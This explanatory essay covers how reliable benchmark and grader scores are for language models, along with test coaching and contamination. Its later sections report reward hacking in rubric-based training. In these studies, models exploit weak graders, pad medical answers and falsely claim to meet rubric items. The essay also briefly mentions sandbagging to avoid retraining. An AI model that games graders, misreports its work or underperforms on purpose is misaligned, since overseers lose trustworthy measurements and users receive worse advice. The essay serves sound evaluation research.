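Regrading a trace averages out a grader's inconsistency, which is often small. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian essays three times each. Variation between repeats made up only 7.8% of the variance, while differences in the graders' strictness made up 16.7%. One or two readings were enough for every grader to be consistent with itself. Averaging three readings didn't make the graders accurate, however. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best model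 grader's scores were further from a trained person's scores than a second trained person's were.

Anand found that having each grader grade each trace only once was best at every budget examined. With 120 gradings per system, the best design for MT-Bench was 30 questions and four graders. Anand also found that 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first exact copies, because the service was returning stored replies. If this had gone unnoticed, the graders would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

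Rerunning the tested model can be more useful, as the correction to the 1993 study suggests. If each model attempts each task only once, nobody can tell a lasting weakness from an unlucky attempt. Suppose that 0.40 of the 0.60 for model by task in the invented example is variation between attempts. Running five tasks four times each, with one grader and a fresh residual error for each trace, would then give a coefficient of 0.76. That is close to the 0.82 for 20 different tasks, so reruns are useful if experts have to write every task. If only 0.10 comes from variation between attempts, the same reruns give 0.68.

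The split has to come from data because variation between attempts depends on the model and the task. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that this variation was 0.27 for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B but close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Those scores were average ratings of conversation, but if a model solved a hard mathematics problem half the time, its pass-or-fail score would vary between attempts as much as such a score can.

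### Few models, and tasks that are nearly copies

A testing company can try out its questions on thousands of students, but a developer may have only ten models, several from the same family. The estimate of the variance between models is then very rough and depends on which models the developer includes. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between systems made up 4.2% or less of the variance on three of the four sets of questions. Counting different prompts for the same model as separate systems can also make a benchmark seem more dependable than it is. With all nine graders, the limit for MT-Bench fell from 0.60 to 0.40 when Anand measured how well it separated the models themselves.

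If the models in the invented example were closely matched, with a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.30, the coefficient for 20 tasks and one grader would fall from 0.82 to 0.43 with no change in the error. It therefore helps to report the smallest difference between two models that the benchmark can reliably detect:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The error variance is everything in the coefficient's denominator except the variance between models. For 20 tasks and one grader it is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.065, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.71 points. If the original models' true averages follow a bell curve, only about a third of pairs differ by that much. A benchmark with a coefficient of 0.82 can therefore separate the best models from the worst without showing which of two closely ranked models is better. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that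 Anand recovered were smaller than the smallest difference detectable with a single grader.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are separate samples of what the developer wants to measure. Benchmark writers often make new problems by changing the names and numbers in old ones. Suppose the 20 tasks are five versions each of four problems, and a model that is good at one version is equally good at the others. The developer has only four tasks' worth of evidence about the models' strengths, and the true coefficient is about 0.62. A developer who treated the versions as 20 separate tasks would get about 0.88, because the calculation would count skill at those four problems as general skill.

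Brennan describes the same trap in school tests, where examiners can raise reliability by making the tasks more alike, but the scores then support conclusions about a narrower subject. A developer with many versions of each problem should count all versions of a problem as one task when calculating the coefficient.

### A bias that all the graders share

Suppose half the models write in a confident style, and every grader gives that style an extra half point regardless of the reasoning. The extra half point looks like a real difference between models. If style and quality are unrelated, it raises the variance between models from 0.30 to 0.3625, and the coefficient for 20 tasks and one grader rises from 0.82 to 0.85. The higher coefficient makes the scores look more dependable, although the style bonus has made them less accurate.

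Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a shared bias of this kind in real data. They asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled the observers'. Using only unanimous ratings made the match with pupils' learning worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so replacing one grader with another would not have helped much. The estimates of pupils' learning are noisy, but noise alone would not make the models agree so closely.

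A developer can detect a shared bias only by comparing the scores with something outside the panel, such as expert grades or planted errors. Anand compared model graders with experts on summaries of news articles. Increasing the number of articles from 10 to 50 and the number of graders from one to nine raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

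### Ranking models and certifying one

A hospital that wants to know whether a model is good enough to use can't ignore how strict the graders are or how hard the tasks are, so the error variance for this purpose includes three more components:

absolute error = relative error + V(task) / tasks + V(grader) / graders + V(task × grader) / (tasks × graders)

Suppose that in the invented example the task component is 0.20, the grader component is 0.10 and the task-by-grader component is zero. With 20 tasks and one grader, the error variance rises from 0.065 to 0.175, and the 95% interval extends about 0.82 points either side of a model's score. Sharing the tasks among four graders narrows that to 0.57 points either side. In the California data, with eight tasks and one grader, we could be confident that a student was above a standard of 2 only if they scored at least 2.6, and below it only if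 they scored 1.4 or lower.

School results show the same difference. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that testing 100 pupils per school on five tasks would be enough to rank schools with a coefficient of 0.80, but that measuring a school's own level equally well would take about 12 tasks.

Strictness is a particular problem with model graders. The average scores of Sunkavalli's twelve graders spanned 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although all of them ranked the essays about equally well. With a pass mark of 600, one cheap model failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores had passed them. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed another 16%. The adjustment removed the average gap between the model's scores and the human scores, but not the model's errors on individual essays.

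Generalizability theory also has a coefficient for decisions at a pass mark, which readers can easily mistake for the chance of a correct decision. Zhu calculated it for the science answers with known verdicts. At four different pass marks, the grader made the right decision 90% to 96% of the time, but the coefficient was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even a perfect grader would have had a coefficient of only 0.54 to 0.68, so the coefficient can't replace a comparison with expert decisions.

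### Planning a graded benchmark

A developer should first decide whether the benchmark will rank models or certify them, and which tasks the conclusion should cover. The developer should then run a trial in which every grader scores every trace. With ten models, 30 tasks, two attempts per task and four graders, that requires 2,400 gradings. Model graders can do this cheaply, but people would need months, so a developer using experts might try three models and ten tasks and accept rougher estimates.

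The developer can then put the trial's variance components into the formulas and compare designs that cost the same. If the model-by-task component dominates, the developer should spend the money on new tasks. If the model-by-grader component dominates, the developer should improve the grading instructions, then divide the tasks among more graders. If attempts at the same task vary widely, repeating runs may be the cheapest fix.

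Published results should include the components, the smallest detectable difference, and the models and graders in the trial, since other models and graders could give different figures. But Anand estimated that, among 227 papers that compared systems using model graders, only about 46% reported any measure of uncertainty and only 20% stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

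## What happens to a score once people or models are trained towards it?

A benchmark, even one with many tasks and graders, can stop measuring reasoning once developers train models to do well on it. Teachers have the same problem when students prepare for an exam, because a high score may reflect preparation more than ability.

Some preparation is harmless. A student who knows the format of the Watson-Glaser test wastes no time on the instructions, so her score may be more accurate. But if she practises on the actual questions, she may simply remember the answers. She can also learn tricks that work only on carelessly written tests, such as ruling out options that contain "always" or "never". If graders use a rubric, she can tailor her essays to it. For example, the top level of the VALUE rubric requires the student to acknowledge the limits of her position, so she can add "This view has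 its limits" to the end of any essay.

Two of Kuncel's conditions for a meaningful gain help distinguish learning from coaching. The gain should predict important outcomes, and a gain in some other ability should not explain it. Coaching can easily meet the second condition, because a month of drilling for one test will probably raise students' scores on it while their SAT scores stay the same. To identify the gain as coaching, a researcher would have to show that the drilled students later do no better at work that requires critical thinking than similar students who did not drill.

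### A test used as a lesson plan

The Critical-Thinking Assessment Test (CAT), developed at Tennessee Tech University, has 15 short-answer questions about evaluating evidence and solving practical problems. Its developers encourage teachers to use the questions as models for exercises in their own subjects. Possin (2020), in *CAT Scan*, calls this teaching to the test. The suggested wording of the exercises is almost identical to the test's, so he is unimpressed by the modest gains of students who have practised on them.

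In one study, students who spent six hours learning to score the CAT with its official manual then did significantly better than a control group on both the CAT and a set of similar questions. Possin finds neither result surprising. The gain on the similar questions shows that the students had learned more than the answers to particular items, but not that they would reason better about problems unlike those on the test. Possin accepts that the CAT covers real skills in scientific reasoning, so practising for it could improve them.

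That defence of teaching to the test works only if graders reward the right things, and Possin doubts that they do. Several CAT questions ask for alternative explanations of some data. In an example he wrote to resemble them, more and more diners report on a review site that local restaurants made them ill. A good answer is that more people now use the site. But he learned at a training workshop that scorers also accept explanations with no evidence behind them, because the developers want to reward creativity. One such explanation is that people are becoming genetically more prone to these symptoms.

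Exercises modelled on the CAT also never include a case in which the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis. Students could therefore gain marks while becoming too ready to dismiss good evidence, and the CAT would not reveal it. A teacher could check for this by adding such a case.

### High marks for empty essays

Coaching can be especially effective when a program does the scoring. Les Perelman and three students built a generator of grammatical nonsense to show that e-rater, the essay-scoring program from ETS, paid no attention to meaning. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports that he submitted 38 of the generated essays to a practice service for the GRE, and 16 received the top mark. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, close to the service's limit.

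In response, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a detector that separated Babel-generated essays from genuine ones without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human graders had already given all 76 the lowest score or called them unscorable. Perelman thinks the detector addresses the wrong problem, since no student could use the generator in an exam room. But students can learn to write longer essays with rarer words, and those essays would make enough sense to escape the detector.

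It is less clear how well this works. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 ETS experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with rarer ones left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged, though a coached student could replace far more than 5%. Perelman cites another ETS study, in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human graders did. The researchers suggested that some students had memorised long passages at coaching schools. These passages are fluent and well organised, but a person may notice that they don't quite fit the question.

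### Students who don't try

Scores can also be too low because students have no reason to make an effort. Liu, Bridgeman and Adler, three ETS researchers, tested this in 2012 with 757 students at a research university, a master's-level institution and a community college. Memory Key's *The role of motivation on academic performance* summarises the experiment. The researchers gave every student the same general test of college skills but randomly varied what the consent form said about how the scores would be used. The table gives average scores on the multiple-choice part, adjusted for earlier admission scores.

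| Use of the scores, according to the form | Second-year students | Final-year students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 455 | 460 | 5 |
| Averaged with others at the college | 458 | 466 | 8 |
| May go to the student's teachers or to employers | 460 | 469 | 9 |

Students who thought teachers or employers might see their scores did 0.41 standard deviations better on average than those told the scores were only for research. One sentence on a form raised scores about as much as the average critical thinking course does.

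The effect could badly distort a college's estimate of how much its students learn. The difference between second-year and final-year students would be 14 points if the second-years had the research-only form and the final-years expected employers to see their scores, but zero if the forms were swapped.

ETS (2012) concluded that earlier research had probably underestimated how much students learn in college. ETS sells the test and has an interest in that conclusion, but the table partly supports it, because the difference between years was larger when students had more reason to try. In their review of critical thinking tests, Liu and colleagues suggest making individual scores reliable enough for students to use, for example as a certificate.

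A language model's score can also understate its ability. Developers can often set how long a model reasons before it answers, and testing it at a low setting is a little like testing students who rush. A company that compares its own model at the highest setting with a rival's at the lowest makes the same mistake as the college with two different forms. Safety researchers also worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to retraining. An evaluator could adapt the 2012 experiment by giving a model the same questions with different statements about how the results will be used.

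### Test questions in the training data

Developers can coach a model without meaning to, because models train on enormous amounts of web text and many benchmarks are public on the web. When benchmark material ends up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can recall an answer or repeat a familiar pattern instead of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish contamination with the test questions from contamination with the practice examples published alongside them.

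A researcher can look for contamination by writing new questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of a benchmark's published questions right but only 78% of the new ones. The new questions might be harder, but if people find the two sets equally difficult, contamination is a more likely explanation for the drop.

Altered questions can provide more direct evidence of memorisation. In the earlier museum problem, 28 pupils and 4 teachers paid £172. With 31 pupils the answer should be £190, so a model that still answers £172 has probably memorised the original answer.

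### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for medical advice, developers may have a model grader check each response against a rubric. The reward is then the weighted share of rubric items the response meets. The model being trained gets far more practice at satisfying its grader than any student could.

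In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The table shows how often all three rejected a rubric item that the training grader had newly started to mark as met.

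| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% during training | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the outside graders on 83% of medical items, so a developer who had validated it only on ordinary answers might have thought it good enough. Training then rewarded answers that exploited its mistakes. For example, the weak grader often passed an item when the answer contained only one of the two things required. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

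Some of the gains also disappeared on other questions. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

Even a strong grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong grader, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers earned more marks and lost few for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their outside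 graders may share blind spots with the training graders.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal. Medical training raised a small model's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care in too much text.

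The researchers attribute much of the fall to adding up points. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to write. They therefore grouped related items, gave credit only when an answer met every item in a group, and added conditions that would cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

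A model grader applied both sets of criteria, so physicians might have judged the answers differently. Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In writing and dialogue, model graders without a rubric usually preferred the trained model.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports behaviour even closer to a student writing to the rubric. During training, a model increasingly stated that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. At one stage, all eight of its attempts received full marks on 41.2% of the tasks, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between attempts on those tasks. These studies concern finished answers, but rewarding a reasoning trace for how it looks can similarly make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

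### Safeguards

Hiding test questions prevents developers from training models on them, but scores become less reliable if developers repeatedly use the same hidden test to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same 500 hidden questions, and each version has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. The best version will score about 74% on average, by luck alone. If the developer publishes that score, it will overstate the model's ability, because the model's expected score on a new set of questions is still 70%. Test makers therefore need to replace hidden questions regularly, and include some old questions in each new set to check whether it is equally difficult. Hiding questions also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, so test makers should publish questions once they retire them.

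**Training and evaluation should use separate graders.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a model on new scenarios every 20 training steps. The training grader and a stronger grader from another model family both score the answers. If the gap between their scores widens, that suggests the model is learning what the training grader rewards, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one grader is stricter. Both graders could still share a bias, so people should grade a sample as well.

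A developer can also test the reward before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer who saw those figures would know the rubric needed fixing.

**Developers can measure outcomes the rubric doesn't mention.** For a medical model, these could include the number of false claims and whether doctors who use its advice make better decisions. Measuring doctors' decisions applies Kuncel's condition that a gain should predict something important. Developers can apply his other condition by checking whether something simpler explains a change in the score. For instance, the length of the trained model's answers might have explained the fall on the physicians' criteria, but shortening them by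 42% made no difference.

If developers later add one of these outcomes to the reward, they will need a new outcome for evaluation, because they will then be training the model towards the old one too.
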